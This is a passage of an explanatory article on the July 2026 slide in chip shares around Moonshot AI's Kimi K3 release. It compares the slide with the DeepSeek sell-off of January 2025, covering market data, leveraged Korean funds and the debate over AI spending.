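# The July 2026 fall in chip stocks after Kimi K3, and the comparison with DeepSeek

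## Kimi K3, the DeepSeek shock of 2025 and the chip boom before July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, the largest AI model any company had yet promised to let the public download. Chip and technology shares fell in the United States and across Asia around the same time, and many commentators called it a second "DeepSeek moment", meaning a sharp fall in technology shares set off by an unexpectedly strong or cheap Chinese AI model. The first came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost about $590 billion of market value in a day. The label implies that Kimi K3 caused the fall. It also suggests that shares may recover, as Nvidia's did in 2025 while spending on AI kept growing. But chip shares were far higher in July 2026 than eighteen months earlier, and after such a rise they could have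 fallen for reasons unrelated to Moonshot.

### What Moonshot announced

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text or computer code one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and AI companies measure and bill use of their models by the million tokens. The model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training as the model processes enormous amounts of text. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training is a large upfront cost, while inference adds a cost with every request. Both require chips, but a discovery that reduces demand for training chips does not necessarily reduce demand for inference chips.

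OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers, sell access to their best models but keep the weights on servers they control. Moonshot releases open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can download and run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then offer the same model for sale, or alter it for private use, without paying the developer for each token. But companies that use open models often need more technical skill, and they have to rent AI chips from cloud providers to host them, as Gordon (2026) noted in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

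Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of material it can take into account at once) of one million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). It accepts images as well as text. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, previously the largest open model, had 1.6 trillion parameters, as Willison (2026) noted in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, and Moonshot's earlier K2.6 had one trillion. Moonshot AI conceded that K3 performed worse overall than two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 cost less than either, but far more than Chinese developers' models usually do.

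K3 needs less calculation than its 2.8 trillion parameters suggest. It is a "mixture of experts", a model whose layers contain 896 small sub-networks, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot's technical report of 27 July, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), put the number of parameters used for each token at 104 billion, under 4% of the total. On launch day, the newsletter Latent Space had underestimated it at about 50 billion in *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026). All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to sit in fast memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. K3 therefore needs little calculation for its size but a lot of memory, so investors in memory chips might reasonably interpret it differently from investors in processors.

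The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, Willison reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a compressed four-bit format. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to store the weights. Moonshot recommended running the model on linked clusters of 64 or more AI processors. Anyone can download K3, but those who can run it are mostly cloud companies and large firms.

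Much of the announcement concerned efficiency. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, and the record it keeps to do this grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention replaces much of that record with a running summary of fixed size. According to Latent Space, the company said this made the model produce text up to 6.3 times faster as the context approached a million tokens. A second technique, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. Moonshot estimated that this raised training efficiency by about 25% for less than 2% extra cost, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*. Moonshot claimed that the changes together let it get roughly 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as it had with K2, its July 2025 model.

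The announcement included no training cost for K3, whereas DeepSeek's training cost was widely repeated in January 2025.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, was small compared with the companies whose shares the model was said to have moved. Its backers include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, Gordon wrote, and in May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of over $20 billion. Its financial adviser put annual recurring revenue above $200 million, so investors were paying roughly a hundred times revenue. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. American export controls bar Chinese developers from the most advanced AI processors, and Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said this is why the company worked on efficiency: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute."

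### The hour of release

The exact time the news came out on 16 July matters because share prices move by the minute, but press accounts disagree even about the day. Reuters, in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), reported from Beijing that the launch was on Friday 17 July, while American outlets gave Thursday 16 July. They differ mostly because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer.

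Moonshot appears to have announced K3 between noon and 3 p.m. New York time on Thursday 16 July, while the stock market was open. Willison, a programmer who lives in California, wrote that day that Moonshot had announced K3 "this morning". His feed stamps the post at 20:19 UTC, which is 1.19 p.m. in California and 4.19 p.m. in New York. If he meant his own morning, the announcement came before 3 p.m. in New York. *月之暗面发布2.8万亿参数模型Kimi K3* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News), placed the release "late at night" on 17 July. The article was posted at 11.20 that morning, so it must mean the hours just after midnight in Beijing, which was noon on Thursday in New York.

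The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gave an earlier time than the other two accounts. Its article *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026) put the launch on the evening of 16 July, Beijing time, which would be Thursday morning in New York. The article appeared four days later, and "evening" may loosely mean after midnight, so the window from the other two accounts seems the better estimate. Some traders may have known the outline early, because several accounts on X were sharing K3's parameter count before the formal announcement, according to Latent Space.

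American investors therefore probably had between one and four hours of Thursday's session to trade on the announcement. Asian stock exchanges had closed, so investors there could not respond before Friday. Nobody outside Moonshot could yet run the model independently, though customers could use K3 through the company's website, apps and programming interface. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that K3 had been available "for only hours" and that early benchmarks might flatter it. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the date it had promised, more than a week after the first wave of selling began.

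### 27 January 2025

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies and largely owns them. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model which it had built on V3. R1 wrote out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, a method that OpenAI had brought to market four months earlier with o1. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60, and it gave away R1's weights under a licence that permitted almost any use.

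The most widely repeated figure was the $5.6 million training cost from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The final training run took 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek multiplied those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million left out its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips rather than renting them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The figure also excluded the extra training for R1, the model that had caused the excitement, but DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000. The $5.6 million was a fair figure for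 the last training run, but many people took it as the cost of becoming a company that can make such a model, and compared it with the entire budgets of American rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that January that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek's saving was real but much smaller than the headlines implied.

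The selling began only when DeepSeek's chat app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, a month after V3 and its cost figure were published and a week after R1 was released. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. The company lost roughly $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the previous September. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%. Vistra and Constellation Energy, which sell electricity, fell 28% and 21%. Neither faced Chinese competition, but investors reasoned that if good models needed far less computing, the world would need fewer data centres and less electricity to run them.

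Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day and had recovered nearly all of the loss by the third week of February. They then fell again for a different reason. By early April, when President Trump's tariffs were driving down markets generally, they were 37% below their January high, well past the 20% fall that usually defines a bear market. They passed their pre-DeepSeek price in June, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. An investor who bought at the close on 27 January would have been down a fifth in April and up more than half at the end of the year.

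The spending that DeepSeek was supposed to make unnecessary also grew. Eight days after the crash, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and it eventually invested about $91 billion. Amazon planned to spend around $100 billion and spent about $130 billion. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, connected the recovery in American technology shares with such announcements, including multibillion-dollar investments by OpenAI and Anthropic. The sequence refutes the strongest version of the January fear, that cheaper training would soon cut orders for chips. It is much weaker evidence that cheap models raise such orders, because American companies had planned a good part of the spending before DeepSeek drew Wall Street's attention and might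 have increased it anyway.

### The chip boom

This spending is called capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys long-lived assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud services and data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They use some of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest, and AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers. In late January 2026 Meta forecast $115–135 billion of capex for the year, and in early February Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion and Amazon about $200 billion. Even at the low end, these forecasts together came to about two-thirds more than the three companies had spent in 2025.

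The money then goes to a fairly small number of suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Each processor also needs memory beside it, and memory makers' shares rose the most in 2025. Nvidia gained 39% that year, while Samsung Electronics gained about 125%, Micron about 240% and SK Hynix about 275%.

The gap has a physical cause. An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers fit it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right against the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so moving a factory line to HBM removes more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM. New factories take years to build. By the winter of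 2025–26, makers of phones, personal computers and servers were competing for the remaining supply, and in February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would nearly double in a single quarter. A memory maker's costs hardly change when its prices rise, so most of the increase goes to profit. When prices fall, most of the decrease comes out of profit. Memory shortages have often ended in gluts, and a modest shortfall in demand can remove a large share of the industry's earnings.

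Accounts of July 2026 often cite two share indices. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) follows 30 chip companies listed in the United States, including foreign ones such as TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. It rose about 42% in 2025. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, rose about 76% that year, its best since 1999, and passed 5,000 for the first time in January 2026. AI accounted for only part of the KOSPI's rise, as investors also welcomed the Korean government's pressure on companies to treat small shareholders better. But Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had grown so much that by July 2026 they made up about half of the index, so funds tracking the South Korean market depended heavily on the price of memory chips. If both companies' shares fell 10% and no other Korean share moved, the KOSPI would fall about 5%.

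AI and technology shares drove much of the American market's rise in 2026, and chipmakers soared in the months before July, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The same article described the chip losses of 17 July as a continuation of "a recent bout of volatility", so the shares were already volatile before most investors had heard of K3.

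## What fell, when, and how it differed from January 2025

South Korea's chipmakers fell on 16 July, before Moonshot had announced anything. Samsung Electronics lost 8.77% and SK Hynix 11.53%, the Korean business daily Financial News reported in *'Sell-side circuit breaker' sends KOSPI down 4.46% to 6,516* (2026). The Seoul exchange closes at 3.30 p.m., which is 2.30 a.m. in New York, hours before the earliest reported launch time.

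The table lists the main closing moves of the following two weeks, in the order the sessions ended. Moonshot made its announcement during the New York session in the second row.

| Session | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|
| 16 July, Seoul | KOSPI −6.4%, Samsung −8.8%, SK Hynix −11.5% |
| 16 July, New York | SOX −4.3%, Nasdaq Composite −1.5%, Nvidia −2.4%, Micron −5.7%, SanDisk −12.6% |
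| 17 July, Taipei | Taiwan's TAIEX index −6.5%, TSMC −7.3% |
| 17 July, Tokyo | Nikkei 225 −4.0%, SoftBank −9.0%, Kioxia −16.1% |
| 17 July, Seoul | Closed for Constitution Day |
| 17 July, New York | SOX −1.6%, Nasdaq Composite −1.4%, S&P 500 −1.0% |
| 20 July, Seoul | KOSPI −4.5%, Samsung −4.3%, SK Hynix −4.2% |
| 20 July, New York | Nasdaq Composite −0.05%, S&P 500 −0.2% |
| 21 July, Seoul | KOSPI +3.6%, Samsung +6.2%, SK Hynix +4.1% |
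| 27 July, New York | SOX −2.2% |
| 28 July, Seoul | KOSPI −10.8%, Samsung −13.4%, SK Hynix −14.7% |
| 29 July, Taipei | TSMC −3.5%, UMC −9.7% |
| 29 July, Tokyo | Kioxia −13.9% |
| 29 July, Seoul | KOSPI −6.0%, SK Hynix −9.6% |
| 30 July, Seoul | KOSPI −1.2%, Samsung −0.7%, SK Hynix −5.6% |
| 30 July, New York | SOX +8.2%, Micron +18.4%, SanDisk +26.0% |
| 31 July, Seoul | KOSPI +17.9%, Samsung +26.8%, SK Hynix +29.95% |

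### The first wave, 16 to 21 July

The KOSPI had been falling for more than three weeks by then. It closed at a record 9,114.55 on 22 June and lost 9.99% the next day (The Korea Times, 2026). On Monday 13 July it fell almost 9%, which *Korea’s AI-heavy market now sets the tone for global stocks* (Hsu, Yokoyama and Kondo, 2026) attributed to fresh doubts about future demand for AI. *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press (AP) market report for 17 July, listed two large falls in the index that week, of 8.9% and 6.4%. The first was Monday's, so the second must be Thursday's. The KOSPI went into the holiday weekend 25% below its June peak.

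In New York on Thursday, chip shares in the S&P 500 and the SOX both fell 4.3%. Memory and storage makers fell furthest, with SanDisk down 12.6% and Seagate 10%, while Nvidia lost only 2.4%. Reuters' report on the close, *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), did not mention K3. It focused on investors' already high expectations of chipmakers, since the sector fell even though TSMC had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly profit. Most of the American market was healthy, and an equally weighted version of the S&P 500 closed at an all-time high that day, as Bloomberg's Leon and Stamm noted in *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers*.

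SK Hynix's American shares fell 13.69%, one of the day's worst falls. The company had only recently listed in New York, where its shares trade after Seoul has closed. Most of the American fall probably reflected the 11.5% that the Korean shares had lost a few hours earlier. That leaves only two or three percentage points to be explained by later news.

Investors in Taiwan and Japan could first respond to K3 on Friday 17 July. Taiwan's index fell 6.47% and TSMC fell 7.29%, while Tokyo's Nikkei fell more than 6% at one point and closed 4.03% lower, according to Financial News' *Constitution Day Saved the KOSPI* (2026). Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, fell 16.1%, partly because an American court had ruled against it on patent damages. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that many traders treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9.0%, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced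 their second DeepSeek shock*.

South Korea's stock exchange was closed on 17 July for Constitution Day, so any report of a KOSPI fall on that date is wrong. Korean investors knew about the fall elsewhere, and Financial News reported that one joke on share-trading message boards was that Monday should be a holiday too.

Reports from Friday morning in New York make that session look worse than it was. At 9.55 a.m. the SOX was down 3.9%, and Leon and Stamm reported that it had entered a bear market. It closed down 1.6%, still 20% below its June high, according to Shin (2026) in *KOSPI Closes Down Over 4%, Barely Holding Above 6,500*. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.40%, according to *Wall Street Closes Lower as Nasdaq Leads Market Decline on July 17* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Nvidia was down 2.8% early in the day, and Apple briefly overtook it as the world's most valuable company, but by 2 p.m.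 Nvidia's loss had narrowed to 1.2%.

The comparison with DeepSeek also spread on Friday, though journalists differed widely on how much of the fall they attributed to K3. Leon and Stamm wrote that K3 had "triggered" the selling and that "investors drew parallels with last year's 'DeepSeek moment'". They quoted Andrew Tyler of JPMorgan, who told clients that fear of a possible "DeepSeek 2.0" had weighed on technology shares overnight. Choe wrote that chip shares had already been under pressure "for weeks", and that K3 "further shook markets" because, like DeepSeek's model, it was a cheap rival that might reduce demand for chips. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone wrote that the release "added further fuel" to a sell-off. Gordon's headline called it a second DeepSeek shock, but he wrote in the article that chip shares were already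 falling and that K3 "seemed to make things worse". By the end of the month, Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* had simplified the story, giving Moonshot as "the reason why" chip shares had tumbled.

The Seoul stock market reopened on Monday 20 July, after two days of falling chip shares elsewhere. The KOSPI started 2.6% lower, climbed back to within six points of Thursday's close, then fell again and finished down 4.46% at 6,516.27. Institutions such as Korean fund managers and brokers sold a net 919 billion won ($621 million) of shares. Foreign investors bought a net 515 billion won and individual Koreans 349 billion won, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI falls toward 6,500 as chip sentiment remains weak*.

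Samsung and SK Hynix each fell slightly less than the index that Monday, while insurers fell about 8%, machinery makers about 7% and Hyundai Motor 6%, by Shin's account. There is no obvious reason a cheap Chinese AI model would hurt Korean insurers. The war between the United States and Iran had escalated over the weekend and the price of oil had jumped, which would hurt most companies in a country that imports nearly all its oil. Samsung and SK Hynix had also already taken much of their losses on Thursday.

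American shares barely moved on Monday, and chip and memory shares steadied, according to the financial news service TradingKey. Financial News (2026) reported that the KOSPI rose 3.56% to 6,747.95 on Tuesday, and cited record exports of semiconductors and other goods. That left the index about 1% below its last close before K3. Samsung's shares were already higher than before the announcement, and SK Hynix's were less than 1% lower.

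### The slump and the rebound, 27 to 31 July

The KOSPI was still at about 6,756 on Monday 27 July, within 1% of its level before K3. It then fell 17% in three days.

Moonshot released K3's weights that Monday, but investors had other news to consider. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, had a very strong first day of trading in Shanghai, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 5% after a report that the company might guarantee about $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard listed both among the reasons for Tuesday's slump, along with the growing popularity of cheap Chinese models such as K3 and reports that Chinese companies were developing their own chip-making equipment.

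On Tuesday 28 July the KOSPI fell 10.84%. SK Hynix lost 14.65% and Samsung 13.39%, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). This time foreign investors led the selling. They sold a net 4.98 trillion won ($3.41 billion) of shares, and individual Koreans bought most of those shares.

On Wednesday, SK Hynix reported that its quarterly profit had risen sixfold. Investors had expected more, and its shares fell nearly 20% before closing 9.6% lower, as Reuters' Hunter, Wee and Lee reported in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*. The KOSPI fell as much as 12.6% and closed down 6%, almost 40% below its June peak. Chip shares fell elsewhere in Asia too, with Kioxia down 13.9% and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC down 9.7%. In Tokyo, however, unfashionable shares such as Nintendo and Sony rose strongly. Jon Withaar of Pictet Asset Management took this as a sign of forced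 selling, since funds that had bet on chipmakers and against companies like Nintendo would have to buy back shares in those companies as they sold their chip shares.

Samsung reported good results on Thursday, and the KOSPI rose more than 5% in early trading. The index then fell back to close 1.23% lower at 5,593.56 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI ‘Closes Lower Again’*). Individual Korean investors, who had bought heavily on Tuesday, sold on Thursday.

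On Friday 31 July the KOSPI rose 17.91% in a single day, from 5,593.56 to 6,595.45, after three days of losses. It was the largest one-day rise in the index's history, beating the 11.95% set in October 2008, according to BusinessToday's *South Korean Stocks Rocket Record 18% As Chip Rally Lifts Kospi* (2026). SK Hynix rose 29.95%, the most the exchange's daily limit allows. The SOX had gained 8.19% in New York overnight after Microsoft and other large technology companies reported good results from their cloud businesses, according to *KOSPI Soars 17% in a ‘Rocket-Like’ Rally* (Park, 2026). Foreign investors bought a net 7.22 trillion won of Korean shares, more than double the previous record, and individual Koreans sold a record 8.25 trillion won, according to Money Today (2026). Many of those individuals had therefore bought during Tuesday's crash, held on through two more days of losses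 and sold as prices recovered.

The rally erased Samsung's losses from the previous three sessions, but not all of SK Hynix's. SK Hynix had fallen about 27% from Monday's close to Thursday's, and a share that falls 27% has to rise 37% to recover. It ended the week about 5% lower than on Monday. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally*, wrote that the rally erased the three sessions' losses, and gave SK Hynix's loss as 29.9%, which appears to be the sum of the three daily percentages.

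Over July as a whole the KOSPI lost 22%, Samsung 21% and SK Hynix 35%, according to Bloomberg's Lee and Cha (2026), in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*. It was the index's worst month since the global financial crisis, after a first half in which, as Fortune (2026) noted, it had more than doubled. Closing prices show how much of this came before K3:

| | 30 June to 16 July (before K3) | 16 July to 31 July (after K3) |
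|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | about −19% | −3% |
| Samsung Electronics | about −23% | +3% |
| SK Hynix | about −30% | −7% |

These figures show that most of the July fall in South Korean shares came before Moonshot announced K3. They do not rule out an effect from K3, since the shares might have recovered sooner without it, and they do not cover other markets. An article that gives the monthly losses and K3's release date, but not the dates of the losses, will mislead its readers.

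The SOX followed a similar path up to 17 July. It had doubled in the first half of the year and had lost 18.2% in July by that Friday's close, according to van Doorn's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026). It fell about 6% over 16 and 17 July, the only two of those sessions that K3 could have affected. Seven of the worst performers on van Doorn's list had still more than doubled since January. On 29 July, Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported that most chip shares were still up for the year and that the wider American market was close to its record.

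### Leveraged funds and borrowed money

South Korean shares moved so much in both directions partly because of how investors had paid for them. Two of the world's largest chipmakers rose by more than a quarter in one day, which a calm change of view about memory chips would not explain.

In late May 2026 the Korean government allowed exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on the stock market) that multiply the daily return of a single company's stock. Officials wanted to attract money that was going into similar products abroad. The total value of sixteen such funds rose from 4.4 trillion won on 27 May to 11.9 trillion won on 15 July, according to figures from the broker Mirae Asset Securities reported by Financial News.

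To see why these funds enlarge a fall, take one that promises twice the daily return of SK Hynix:

1. Investors put in 100 billion won. The manager borrows another 100 billion, or uses derivatives to the same effect, and holds SK Hynix shares worth 200 billion.
2. The shares fall 10%. The holding is now worth 180 billion won. The debt is still 100 billion, so the investors' part is worth 80 billion, a loss of 20% as promised.
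3. To deliver twice the next day's return, the manager needs a holding of twice 80 billion, or 160 billion. The fund has 180 billion, so the manager must sell 20 billion won of shares.

The manager sells because the price fell, not because anyone in this example has changed their mind about SK Hynix, and the selling can push the price down further. After a 10% rise, the manager would have to buy 20 billion won of shares instead. In general, a fund with assets *A* that promises *L* times the daily return must trade *A* × *L* × (*L* − 1) × *r* when the share price moves by *r*. Funds that bet against a share have a negative *L*, but *L* × (*L* − 1) is still positive, so their managers also sell after a fall and buy after a rise, which adds to the other funds' trades instead of offsetting them.

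If all sixteen funds promised double the daily return, their managers would have had to sell about 2.4 trillion won of shares, or the equivalent in derivatives, after the falls of roughly 10% on 16 July. The funds would then have held around 9.5 trillion won, and Monday's fall of just over 4% would have required them to sell about 0.8 trillion won more. Korean institutions sold a net 0.92 trillion won that Monday. The estimate is rough and ignores money that investors added or withdrew, and the exchange's figures do not separate these trades from ordinary selling by pension funds and insurers. But the similar amounts suggest that a good part of Monday's institutional selling may have come from funds keeping to their promised multiple rather than from a judgement on Moonshot.

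The daily reset also costs the funds' investors money when prices swing. SK Hynix's shares fell about 5% over the four sessions from 28 to 31 July, but a fund that doubled each day's return would have lost about 19%.

Ordinary borrowing forces sales more abruptly. Suppose an investor buys 100 million won of shares with 40 million of savings and 60 million borrowed from a broker. Korean brokers commonly require the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, or 84 million won here. If the shares fall more than 16%, the investor must add money or the broker will sell them. SK Hynix fell about 23% over 28 and 29 July. Hunter and colleagues reported that brokers were forcibly closing losing positions, and quoted Frank Benzimra of Société Générale as saying that the shares falling were those "in which you have the most leverage".

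Korean officials had seen the danger of leveraged funds before K3. On 16 July, the day of Moonshot's announcement, financial regulators announced tighter rules on the funds, and around the same time they stopped new listings of those that track a single stock. On 29 July the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, apologised for having allowed single-stock funds. From 31 July buyers needed a cash deposit of 30 million won, up from 10 million. Mixo Das, a strategist at JPMorgan, estimated that day that the leveraged funds had nearly finished their forced selling and that hedge funds had cut their borrowing by about 90%.

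The Korea Exchange has two devices for slowing such a spiral. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, stay at least 5% down for a minute, a "sidecar" suspends computer-driven sell orders for five minutes. When the KOSPI falls 8%, a circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes. On 20 July the exchange used only the sidecar, for the 20th time in 2026, but some English versions of Korean reports call both devices circuit breakers, which gives the impression that all trading stopped. The exchange did stop all trading on worse days, including 13 and 28 July. The 13 July halt was the seventh of the year, according to *KOSPI triggers circuit breaker after sharp sell-off in electronics and chip stocks* (2026). There were four such halts in July, a record for one month.

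### The two episodes compared

In January 2025 almost all of the fall came in one session. Nvidia lost 17% of its value on 27 January and the SOX fell about 9%, and both began to recover the next day. In July 2026 the SOX lost less than that over the sessions of 16 and 17 July combined. The 2026 fall was worse because it lasted five weeks, beginning in June and continuing, with interruptions, until 30 July. K3 arrived in the fourth week. The January fall is easier to attribute because it came on a day with one dominant piece of news, while commentators on the longer fall have several possible causes to choose from.

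The biggest losers also differed. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia fell further than Micron, which lost about 12%. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reported that investors feared a threat to "the dominance of AI leaders like Nvidia". On 16 July 2026 Micron fell more than twice as far as Nvidia, and SanDisk more than five times as far. The pattern of losses changed in the same way in Tokyo. In 2025 investors there sold Advantest, which makes equipment for testing Nvidia's chips and was heading for a two-day loss of 18%, according to *Japan tech selloff extends as DeepSeek pressures AI Stocks* (Bloomberg, 2025). On 17 July 2026 Advantest lost 7%, and the memory maker Kioxia lost 16%.

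Nvidia was among the least affected of the large chip companies, whereas it should have been among the worst hit if investors had mainly feared that K3 would reduce demand for AI processors. But memory shares had risen much further than Nvidia's, and investors taking profits tend to sell their biggest gainers first, so the pattern may reflect profit-taking more than investors' views of Moonshot.

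DeepSeek also interrupted a rising market. The S&P 500 had set a record two trading days before 27 January 2025, and few investors were looking for a reason to sell chip shares. By the close on 15 July 2026, the day before K3, the SOX had already fallen about 15% from its June high. Investors who have just lost money are more easily frightened, and those who have borrowed may have to sell. Equally important bad news could therefore have caused a larger fall in 2026 than in 2025. *DeepSeek shock?* (Financial News, 2026) similarly reported that some analysts saw K3 as a trigger for investors who were already nervous. But Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data told Ji and Pedone that the second shock could reasonably be the bigger one, because the industry had spent so much more in the meantime.

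The greatest difference was in South Korea, where the stock market was closed for a holiday both times. In 2025 it reopened after the Lunar New Year on 31 January, four days after Nvidia's crash. SK Hynix fell almost 10% that day, but the KOSPI lost less than 1%. Korean shares had played little part in the AI boom until then, and most of the index was unrelated to it. By 15 July 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix made up 52% of the index.

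By July 2026, selling could also start in South Korea. The 60-day correlation between the KOSPI and the Nasdaq 100, a measure of how closely they move together, had risen to 0.46, almost three times its five-year average, according to Hsu and colleagues. Fund managers in London and New York had begun to check Seoul before their own markets opened. On 13 July, the KOSPI's fall spread within hours to Wall Street, where SK Hynix's American shares lost 9.3% and pulled down other chipmakers. In January 2025, the selling had reached Seoul last, when most of it was over.

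## The case that K3 threatens spending on AI chips

Investors who held chip shares in July 2026 were counting on data-centre spending to keep rising steeply. In June, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach $650 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). In July, the rating agency Moody's put spending by the six largest at about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, and described the eventual return as "unclear" (Roytburg, 2026, *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*). TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* put 2026 spending at about $700 billion. Ji and Pedone cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of over $1 trillion for 2027, and by late August Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026) gave about $1.2 trillion. The totals differ partly because forecasters count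 different companies.

JPMorgan also expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, to pass $900 billion by 2027. On those figures, they would spend roughly $200 billion more than they brought in that year and would have to cover the difference with savings, borrowing or share sales. In early July, before K3, Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that investors were already unsure which hyperscalers would profit from the spending, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade*.

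Investors feared that heavy spending on AI made sense only while the best AI stayed scarce and expensive, and that a small company under export controls had just released a model close to the best for less. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, said investors in Tokyo and Taipei were "pricing in doubt about whether AI capex will ever pay off", according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). He thought each free model of frontier quality, from any country, weakened the case for the spending a little further.

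K3 could reduce chip sales in two ways. Good models may need less computing than investors had assumed, so that developers buy fewer chips. Or cheap rivals may force American labs to cut their prices, leaving them unable to pay for the data centres that other companies are building for them. The Chinese columnist 象先志 (2026), in *月之暗面带来“第三次冲击”*, distinguished K3 from DeepSeek in a similar way, arguing that DeepSeek had upset assumptions about the cost of computing, while K3 threatened the premium that developers charge for the most capable models.

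### A lead secured by spending

Both arguments gained force because many people had expected American labs to stay well ahead of Chinese ones, and customers to pay extra for American models. They reasoned that more computing generally makes for better models, that American companies could buy far more of it, and that export controls kept the best processors out of China. K3 rattled investors because it seemed to undermine this "conventional wisdom", Gordon wrote. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Some people in Silicon Valley now worried that the gap had shrunk from months to weeks, according to *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026).

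The length of the lead matters because a lab has to recover the cost of each model while customers will still pay extra for it. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until a rival catches up. It would earn $2.4 billion from a one-year lead but only $400 million from a two-month lead. American labs also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is true, some of what an American lab spends on a new model also helps its rivals catch up. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) called this pattern unsustainable for the labs.

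K3 was weaker evidence against the belief than it first appeared. Moonshot did not say how much computing it had used, and it was unclear which chips it had trained K3 on. Moonshot may have caught up with far less computing than its rivals, or had more than outsiders thought. American labs could also respond to a shrinking lead by spending more. The belief would be plainly wrong if Chinese developers matched each new American model within weeks, with much less computing, several times in a row.

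### If good models need fewer chips

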